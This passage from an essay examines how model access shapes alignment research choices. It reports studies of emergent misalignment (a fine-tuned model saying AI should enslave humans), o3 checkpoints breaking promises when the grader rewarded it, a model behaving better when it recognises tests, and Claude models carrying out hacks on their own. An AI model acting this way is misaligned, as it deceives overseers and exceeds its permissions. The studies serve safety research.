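Researchers then began to question whether they had needed to stop analyzing models in terms of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition.

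Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image network that early interpretability researchers used as their standard subject. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for examining it. In a version with later design improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If he is right, one network's flaws helped lead researchers to seek a method they may not have needed. But superposition also had support from small artificial networks and from language models.

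Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found another reason why neurons had looked confusing. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at what makes a neuron active, whereas Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

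Autoencoders may still be useful, and the years spent on them may not have been wasted. A Llama model with eight billion weights has 458,752 neurons, far too many for a small group to examine by hand. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to investigate and describe neurons. AI models were already describing neurons in 2023, but Shone and Dunlap note that the descriptions often fitted poorly. If the newer agents describe them better, the return to neurons may be another case of a problem becoming doable.

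It also shows that researchers could abandon this package more easily than soil biologists could abandon theirs, because the neurons were still available in models that everyone already had.

### Emergent misalignment and small test models

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans.

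The main result came from a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune for a fee, so the discovery did not depend on open weights. The choice of insecure code was partly opportunistic, in the sociologists' sense, because the group adapted its examples from an earlier Anthropic study.

Explaining the effect was harder than producing it. Outsiders couldn't inspect GPT-4o's internals. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in an open-weight Qwen model, but its 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes before training starts. Only about 6% of the model's answers were misaligned, and about a third were incoherent.

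In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published a better set of misaligned "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a fault so that they can study it. The group trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport instead of insecure code. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, which fit into one gigabyte.

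Turner and colleagues also made the change inside the model much smaller. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every weight in a layer, and a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs has 25 million weights. The team instead added a correction that is the product of two lists of numbers, which needs only 10,000 numbers for a layer of that size. One such correction, in a single layer, was enough to cause emergent misalignment, so researchers had very few places to search for what had changed.

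In a companion study, the group found a direction in one model's internal activity that correlated with the misaligned answers. Removing it also greatly reduced misalignment in versions of the model trained on other data. Later researchers could start from these models instead of making their own. For example, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of misaligned test models with those of the originals to find which neurons produced the bad behaviour.

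A field review, *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, describes emergent misalignment as a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". The small models must have made some of that work possible, but the finding would have attracted people anyway, since experts asked to guess the result before publication had found it very surprising. OpenAI researchers, who could examine GPT-4o's internals and didn't need a small substitute, also studied it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists their paper on "persona features", which used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that control the effect. Surprise probably explains much of why people chose the topic, but the small models better explain why so many outside researchers could study what had changed inside the model instead of only measuring its answers.

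### Open reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but users saw only a summary of it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model of similar ability, and anyone could read its reasoning in full.

Researchers using open-weight models could also interrupt a model's reasoning. Paul Bogdan and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which sentences in a chain of reasoning affect the final answer. They stopped a model before a given sentence, had it continue 100 times, and compared the answers with those it gave when it kept the sentence. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter most. The experiment is impossible if a company hides the reasoning or won't let users restart it in the middle.

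Bogdan and colleagues mainly used a much smaller relative of R1 with 14 billion weights. The full model has 671 billion, which at one byte each would not fit on eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. So DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, which it made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written with R1's help. The small models learned to imitate finished reasoning, whereas R1 learned mainly by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. That difference may not matter for studying which sentences affect an answer, but it matters a great deal for studying how trial and error changes a model's reasoning. A group that can run only the small models may end up answering a slightly different question from the one it started with.

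Well before R1 appeared, researchers were asking whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two closed models sets of examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their written reasoning didn't mention the pattern. Later studies that repeated such tests on R1 continued this line of work with better material. The experiments on individual sentences are stronger evidence that R1 changed which questions researchers asked, though someone may have wanted to do them for years.

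### When a finding holds for only one model

Researchers who use the same model can compare and build on one another's results, but the model's peculiarities can affect all of those results. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Llama in total downloads and as the most common starting point for fine-tuning. Many academic experiments use Qwen models, but according to the newsletter, the results may not carry over to other models.

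That had already happened in research on training models to reason. In June 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues published *Spurious Rewards*, a study of a Qwen maths model with seven billion weights. Rewarding the model for correct answers raised its score on a standard set of maths problems by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding it for wrong answers raised the score by 24.1, and rewarding it at random raised it by 21.4. The random and wrong-answer rewards often produced no gain in Llama models or in OLMo, a family of models from a non-profit institute.

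Shao and colleagues suggested that the training had strengthened a good habit the Qwen model already had, which was to reason by writing computer code, even though it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. A month later, another group offered a different explanation, that the model had probably seen many of the test problems before. When they showed it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in more than half of the cases.

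Whichever explanation is right, anyone who had tested a new training method only on this model could have credited the method with results that came from the model's habits or memory. Cancer researchers made the same kind of mistake when they worked for years on mutated copies of p53 without knowing it. *Spurious Rewards* is about mathematics, but alignment researchers use many of the same models and training methods.

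Tigges and colleagues reported that a Qwen model predicts text almost as well if it keeps only 320 of the 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%) in the parts it uses for each word. Their sparsity figures came from that model alone. A few weeks later, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same standard to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The smaller share in larger models supports the general idea, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per word as the smallest. The check took less than three weeks because so many open models were available.

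Most researchers don't make such checks. *Modelpedia* reports that most of its findings rest on one model and one dataset. Testing several model families multiplies the work, and until recently researchers had little guidance on what should carry over from one model to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes asking separately whether a mechanism does the same job in another model, appears at the same stage of training, or sits in the same place. In a test of attention heads that attend to the previous word, when the heads appeared in training was very consistent across models and where they sat was much less so, which shows that a finding can generalize in one respect but not another.

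Emergent misalignment has replicated better across models. It first appeared in GPT-4o, and Turner and colleagues later produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one model.

### New questions or faster answers?

If a tool changes which problems researchers choose, they should start on new questions, not just finish their planned work sooner. The LessWrong analysis gives one sign of such a change across the whole field. Before 2023, 88.0% of safety contributions were done without leading models. The share fell to 61.3% in 2023 and stayed between 61% and 65% through 2025. The analysis suggests that the arrival of capable chat models could explain the sudden drop.

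Chatbots became easy to experiment on just as millions of people started using them, which made them an important subject. A researcher might have turned to them in 2023 for either reason. The figures don't distinguish between the two, and everybody got access at about the same time, so there is no comparison group.

Gemma Scope looks like a better opportunity because it made autoencoders readily available for one family of models and not for others. However, Google had released the first Gemma 2 models only about a month earlier, so there is almost no earlier research to compare with. A more recent release may be more useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's internal activity in plain sentences. The team published the training code and ready-trained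 versions for several popular open models. A study could now follow researchers who already worked on those models, along with similar researchers who worked on models without a ready-trained version, and compare how their questions changed. The two sets of models would need to have been about equally popular beforehand, or the comparison would have the same weakness as the one between genes with and without plasmids.

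## Alignment problems that need large compute or closed models

Developers differ in what they let outsiders do with a closed model. The simplest services let users send text and read the reply. Some also show the probability the model gave each word, or let customers fine-tune the model. With the full weights, researchers can run almost any experiment on a finished model. To find out how training produced that model, they also need the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

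| Access | A question it makes doable | A question it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | How often does the model give harmful answers to ordinary requests? | How likely is a harmful answer that doesn't turn up in thousands of tries? |
| Output probabilities | How likely is one particular rare answer? | Does training on one bad habit spread to other behaviour? |
| Training through the developer's service | Does a model trained to write insecure code misbehave elsewhere? | What changed inside the model to cause this? |
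| Full weights | Which internal features produce the bad behaviour? | When during training did they appear? |
| Checkpoints and training data | At what stage did a fault appear, and after which data? | Would it have appeared if the developer had trained the model differently? |

Seeing a model's word probabilities makes a large difference when studying rare answers. If an answer has a one in a million chance of appearing, a researcher who can only read replies needs about three million tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With access to the probabilities, the researcher can calculate the answer's chance from a single run by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. This works only if the service reports the probabilities of those words, and many services report only the few most likely words at each step.

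The question left out of the last row needs a second training run, so the obstacle there is compute, not permission.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) set out an early version of these levels. Most auditors of leading models then had only black-box access, meaning they could send the model text and read its output. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also needed white-box access to the weights and internal calculations, which would let them attack the model more effectively, interpret it and fine-tune it. They also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" information, such as the training data, the code and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors could get white-box access without downloading the weights if the developer let them run experiments on its own machines, much as NDIF does with open models.

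*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a stronger case for black-box tests, which show how a system behaves in practice, work on any design, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Black-box access may be enough for many audits. For example, a regulator who asks how often a model helps with fraud mainly needs to see its answers. Someone who wants to know why the model behaves as it does needs deeper access.

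### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each of the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. Both kinds of model act the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

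In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a separate AI safety organisation, found a way to tell them apart. They had an AI model write thousands of false documents, such as memos, news articles and blog posts, saying that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks.

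One of the styles was the choice between single and double quotation marks, which makes no difference to how a program runs. Let R₁ be the share of programs with single quotes from the copy trained to believe that the grader wants them, and R₂ the share from the copy trained to believe that users want them. If

R₁ − R₂ > 0,

the model follows the grader more than it follows users. For most comparisons the team converted the shares to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a share that is already near 100% has little room to rise. On that scale, going from 90% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 92%.

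Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have taken much less compute, but a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and give the answer it expects the tester to want. The team also tried and failed to change only one belief at a time. They had trained a test model to please OpenAI's leadership, and when its documents said that EU law required a certain style, it reasoned that the leadership must want that style too. The team removed this ambiguity by setting two authorities against each other.

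To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

The team then used four checkpoints of o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, all from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They tested three coding styles and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Four authorities make six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned copies, or 144 in all. Each copy produced about 300 samples on each of 14 sets of tasks, for a total of roughly 600,000.

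The later checkpoints sided with the grader more. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

A second experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

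| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. When the late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the other one, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look safer.

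This is good evidence that the tendency grew during that run, but it comes from one run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was smaller and less certain. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training method many times before they worked reliably, so if someone applied the method to a new model and found nothing, the cause could be poor documents.

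Outsiders could not have done the o3 experiments alone, because they have no access to checkpoints from o3's training. Fine-tuning the finished model would not have been enough, since it could not show how the tendency developed. The paper's list of contributions credits Alexander Meinke of Apollo with the idea and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI with most of the training. The problem became doable only when Apollo, which had the question, and OpenAI, which had the checkpoints, matched their levels of work in Fujimura's sense.

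Outsiders can study part of the question with open models. Redwood Research, a non-profit, had trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one comparison, the average shift in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. In a second open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. These results show that rewarding cheating during training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not what happens in a developer's own training run.

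### Money and computing time

The fine-tuning in this study was not especially expensive, at least on the open model. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per token for each weight in use, and gpt-oss-120b uses about five billion of its weights at a time. One copy therefore needs about

6 × (5 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁷) = 6 × 10¹⁷ calculations.

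A chip that does 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would take 50 minutes per copy, or about 30 hours for all 36, which costs around $100 at a few dollars an hour. Testing the copies and getting the method to work would cost more, but a university group could still afford it. With o3, the obstacle was getting permission rather than paying for compute.

Outsiders are at a larger disadvantage in how much AI help they can buy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much the company's researchers used AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as writing code and running experiments. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), median use in October was $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as before. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day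 adds up to $600,000 per researcher.

Few outside researchers have grants on that scale. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $150,000 fellowships for graduate students in alignment, with $75,000 of each for compute and other research costs. That $75,000 would pay for 31 days at the October rate. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, offered grants of up to £1 million. The largest grant would cover one researcher's agents for about two years, with nothing left for salaries.

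The comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers don't pay at all, so they may use agents for jobs they wouldn't spend grant money on. Heavy use also doesn't prove that the work was good, and some of the researchers complained about "AI slop". But they evidently value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the most advanced agents.

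The $2,400 also leaves out the cost of the chips that run the experiments, but public programmes give outsiders access to some. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which lets researchers apply for time on government and company machines. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 AI chips, in Bristol in 2025. Thirty hours of chip time is a very small request on a machine of that size.

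A public supercomputer makes larger experiments on open models doable, but it doesn't give researchers the weights of closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also give some outside researchers free credit for their services, which lets them run more queries but doesn't give them a higher level of access. Increasing that credit from $1,000 to $100,000 wouldn't help a researcher find out when a fault appeared in a closed model.

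A list of funded projects can't show whether these programmes change what researchers study, because the winners might have done similar work on smaller models without the grant. A better test would compare the questions studied over the next few years by applicants who narrowly won computing time and those who narrowly missed it.

### Models that outsiders can't use

Outside researchers can't use free credit on a model that the developer has not released. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several ways the company was slowing down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused model launches and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The training delay holds back the company's own researchers too and gives outsiders more time to study the models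 they already have, but the pause in launches means that employees can experiment on models that outsiders can't query.

Outsiders then have trouble checking what a company says about its own work. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether anyone could know that the pause was real, since the company might have just finished training some models and already planned to spend those weeks refining them. Another commenter trusted that an employee would expose such a trick, but neither suggested a way for outsiders to check for themselves.

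Outside researchers can also lose access after a safety incident. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic paused outside groups' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after discovering that its Claude models had carried out hacks on their own. The company paused its internal tests only briefly, resuming them with new protections, but gave no date for resuming the outside ones. The longer pause may have been a sensible precaution, since a company can secure its own test environments more easily than someone else's, but it meant that for a time only employees could run such tests.

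*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had already started doing this with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and desks.

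For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access that let it study whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, which nobody could have established by questioning a released model. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published assessment, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on the missing material, but other researchers can't fully check its reasoning.

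### Are the restrictions worth their cost?

Misuse is the most serious reason for restricting access. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that Anthropic decided Mythos 5, a version of its Fable 5 model without safeguards, was too great a cybersecurity risk to release. A company can't recall weights once it has published them, and users can train away a model's safeguards. But restricting Mythos 5 also makes it harder to study Fable 5's refusals. When Fable 5 refuses a request, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the model or a separate safeguard was responsible, and comparing the two versions would help them find out.

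Developers also want to protect the models themselves, and output probabilities can reveal more than intended. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this kind of information to work out the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI then restricted what its service revealed.

Commercial secrecy is harder to assess from outside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information. The company said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to remove details that could help other developers move faster. Anyone who wants AI development to slow down has some reason to accept that, but a company that cared only about its competitive position would want the same redactions, and a reader of the redacted assessment can't tell how much each motive contributed.

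These reasons are much stronger against publishing weights than against letting a few trusted researchers run experiments on the company's machines. They also weaken as a model ages. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and newer models have since surpassed it. Letting independent groups repeat the grader experiments on its checkpoints would add little to what criminals can do, though it might reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models.

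Supervised access is limited by how few people it reaches. Six evaluators can look closely at one company, but they can't provide the variety of questions that new users brought to satellite images when the price fell. Their job is to assess risk, so they have less room for questions whose relevance to risk is not yet clear. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several others. More evaluators would help, but a company that chooses its own evaluators still influences which outside questions get answered.

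### Working for the company

The surest way for a researcher to gain access is to work for a developer. An employee may be able to use checkpoints and unreleased models without negotiating a partnership, but the employer can also change what the employee works on, regardless of which problem the employee thinks is most important. After the hacks, Anthropic reassigned many employees, including about 150 product engineers, according to Gizmodo. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also wrote that Anthropic was moving many researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety.

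Employers don't always suppress bad news. OpenAI helped publish the finding that versions of its own model broke promises more often when they had learned that the grader would reward doing so. It is impossible to say how typical this is, because a study that a company declines to support usually leaves no public record.

If company researchers publish more about training checkpoints than university researchers do, access to the checkpoints is only one possible reason. The company may have wanted those studies, or people already interested in model training may have been more likely to apply for the job. Following researchers who move from a university to a company would not separate these explanations, because their access, salary, colleagues and instructions all change at once.

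Embedded evaluators are a better comparison because they get much of an employee's access while still working for someone else. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. If METR's six evaluators began asking questions that their colleagues without access did not, access would be the more likely reason. However, METR and Anthropic would have agreed beforehand on what the six would study, which could also explain the difference.

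## Whether alignment researchers should choose doable problems

Despite limits on access, most alignment researchers can still choose among several problems. In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most of them choose badly. His post *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the story of the drunkard who searches under the street lamp because the light is better there. Wentworth wrote that most of the field works on easy problems, when it should work on those that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives advanced AI.

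His main explanation is selection, which can happen even if nobody prefers easy problems. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice takes up eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check for themselves. For example, if a thief has fooled a security camera, a model guarding the building might know it while the owners see nothing wrong. Bob takes up debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether those results will matter.

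Employers can select theories as well as people. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes that racing makes alignment hopeless. The other's views might permit a race if interpreted loosely, so the company adopts them.

Wentworth thought selection could not explain everything, because newcomers also seemed to avoid hard problems from the start, which he calls "flinching away". A third researcher, Carol, begins on the same problem as Alice and notices that if someone tampers with the sensors, she can't use their readings to tell whether a solution works. She wonders for a few seconds whether she could do without the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by saying that an easier version would still be progress or that future AI systems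 can do the rest.

Wentworth assumed that the field has gone wrong rather than trying to prove it, because answering every researcher's defence would fill hundreds of pages. He linked to other posts for the arguments. His evidence for the flinching was mostly his impressions of people he had talked to. He also mentioned a workshop where players tried to solve levels of a puzzle game at the first attempt and apparently made the same kind of simplifying assumption as Carol. This is thin evidence for a claim about most of a field. The flinching account is also hard to refute, because Wentworth expects anyone who loses one justification to find another.

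The selection account is more convincing, since it assumes only that funders reward visible results. But Wentworth acknowledged that the easy problems could still be the right ones under this account, so to support his charge he must also argue that they are not.

### Soares on the hard part

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made such an argument two years earlier in *How Various Plans Miss The Hard Bits Of The Alignment Challenge* (2022). He predicted that at some point an AI system's abilities would quickly begin to carry over to many new situations, while the good behaviour it had learned in training would not. He compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but once people became clever enough, they invented birth control.

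Soares then asked whether each research plan would help after that point. Someone might train a second system to report what the first one knows, but the first could develop concepts that the second can't interpret. The first system might also gain new abilities from something other than training, just as humans get much of their knowledge from culture rather than genes, and further training might then fail to correct it. Others proposed dividing the work among narrow AI systems so that no single one becomes dangerous. Soares thought this was an attempt to avoid the problem. He was glad some people were trying that, but worried that hardly anyone was working on the problem itself, and predicted "death by problem not assailed".

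Soares's argument depends on the prediction. If abilities improve gradually and good behaviour keeps pace, many of the plans he criticised do address the real problem. Observing today's models may not settle the question, because he did not expect to see many more warning signs in them than had already appeared. He also wrote most of the researchers' side of the conversation, and said he had probably misunderstood some of their plans.

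### Are the hard problems ready to work on?

A year later, a reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that much of what he called streetlighting was researchers correctly prioritising problems by tractability. The reviewer had argued earlier that many of the supposed core problems are only observations, such as that nobody knows what is going on inside a model's enormous tables of numbers. Mathematicians knew exactly what would count as a proof of Fermat's last theorem, even though it was extremely hard, but someone who tries to "solve" an observation has no such guide. Theorists also disagree about which problems are central, so a researcher who refuses to change course may spend years on the wrong one.

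The reader also defended two of Carol's justifications. Mathematicians and engineers routinely solve a simpler version of a problem first. That is a good reason for Carol to assume for now that nobody tampers with the sensors, as long as she or someone else eventually drops the assumption. Wentworth complains that nobody does, and the technique's frequent success elsewhere doesn't answer that complaint.

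Wentworth thought better recruits would help. He wanted people with about the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who he believed could find approaches to problems where others saw none. He also wanted them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. The reviewer thought he was wrong about the technical background of people already training in alignment, and blamed incentives instead. If funders reward quick results, a physicist will have the same reasons as Bob to produce them.

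Leo Gao, another commenter, said that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. By that standard, a large amount of unimportant alignment research would not show that the field is failing. Wentworth accepted the general point but replied that in alignment the poor work spread most successfully.

People in the field disagree about whether it favors doable problems too much or too little. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), one of the most common answers to a question about the movement's mistakes was that it had relied too much on theoretical argument.

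### Nanda's case for feedback

Researchers who can test their ideas can find out when they are wrong. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team gave up that goal for work it could check on existing models, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In a longer post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team advised researchers to choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a "proxy task" on today's models. Success at the task should give them reason to believe they are closer to the goal.

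The team drew this lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it spent months improving how accurately autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activity with a given number of features. It had focused on an error it could measure precisely, without knowing how small that error had to be. The researchers learned far more when they tried autoencoders on specific tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, where simple classifiers did better.

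In the post's main success story, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour, though Nanda's team doubted it. Researchers had worried for years that models might behave differently when tested, but before 2025 they had hardly any examples to study, and the problem became doable once models improved.

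Nanda's team warned that people can become too good at a proxy task. A lie detector might catch every model that writes down its intention to lie and still miss real deception. The team also recommended limiting open-ended exploration, ideally to about two weeks, before looking for a task that confirms the work's value. This limit could end a slow but important project too early. Lindsey's team spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before finding anything, and might have found nothing if it had started with a proxy task. Nanda's team conceded that some of the field should work this way, but thought too many researchers already did because they enjoyed it.

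In the comments, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain beforehand how their theories would change the world, and to do it within ten years. These examples are persuasive partly because Newton and Darwin succeeded. Many other people must have pursued deep questions for decades and found nothing, and a fair estimate of the odds of success should include them.

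Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that several of them could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. Ngo answered that this kind of work can also do harm, and that he wanted more research based on principles that would let researchers know in advance whether it works. They disagree partly about whether researchers can trust a method before anyone understands why it works.

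#### Interpretability as an exception

Interpretability does not fit neatly into a division between hard and doable problems, because the critics largely exempt it. Soares endorsed it but thought its researchers aimed too low. Ngo counted it as one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed reliably beneficial. Wentworth told Gao that it might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected.

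Yet interpretability researchers depend heavily on small, convenient models, so the critics don't object to convenient materials as such. A researcher can study GPT-2 because it fits on a laptop and still ask a question that matters for much larger systems. However, the critics value ambitious interpretability most, and Nanda's team moved away from it.

#### Leaving the hard part to later systems

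Carol's remaining justification was that future AI systems could do the harder work. Joe Carlsmith has developed this idea into a detailed plan. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that making very advanced AI safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. He concentrates on reaching an "alignment MVP", an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. (MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version that works.)

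On this plan, a modest result is valuable if it helps people trust the next system. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests using AI to run many experiments on evaluation, such as testing ways to supervise models or detect deception. Better evaluation would then let people hand over more of the research to AI. This gives Bob a reason to continue with debate, a possible way to supervise systems that know more than their judges. The plan gives less support to work that improves a current model's behaviour without teaching researchers anything about checking its successors.

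### An example with numbers

Some of these disagreements become clearer with invented numbers. A research group has five years. It can attempt five easy problems, each of which takes a year, has a 50% chance of success and is worth 1 if solved. Or it can spend all five years on one hard problem, which is worth 10 but which it has only a 2% chance of solving each year. The expected values are

easy problems: 5 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

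hard problem: 10 × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.96.

The easy problems are the better choice, even though the hard one is worth twice as much as all five together.

Now suppose the group can spend the first year building a tool that raises its chance of solving the hard problem to 20% a year. With four years left, it can expect

10 × (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 5.9,

more than twice the value of the easy problems.

The tool may not work, though. If it fails and the group continues for four years at 2%, it can expect only 10 × (1 − 0.98⁴) ≈ 0.78. If p is the chance that the tool works, building it is the better choice when

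5.9p + 0.78(1 − p) > 2.5,

which is true if p is above about 0.34, or one in three.

A group that can tell after a year that the tool has failed can switch to four easy problems, worth 4 × 0.5 = 2. The tool then needs only about a one in eight chance of working to be worth trying. A deadline like the one Nanda's team recommends can therefore make people more willing to take risks, as long as they can recognise failure when the deadline comes.

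The result depends on the invented numbers, some more than others:

| Change to the example | Effect |
|---|---|
| The hard problem is worth more than about 26 | Working on it without a tool beats the easy problems |
| Each easy problem is worth less than about 0.38 | Working on the hard problem without a tool beats them |
| A tool that is sure to work raises the yearly chance to only 7% | Building it is about as good as the easy problems |
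| The tool takes three years to build | Building it is still better, at 3.6 |
| The tool takes four years to build | Building it is worse, at 2.0 |

Wentworth would probably object to the value of 1. If solving an easy problem does nothing for humanity's survival, its value is close to zero, and even a 2% chance of solving the hard one is better. Shah would defend the 1 because he thinks modest work reduces the risk. Someone who finds the hard problem too vague might put the chance well below 2%. Nobody has measured these quantities, so we can't tell from the arithmetic who is right, but it shows that they could agree on every step of the reasoning and still choose different problems.

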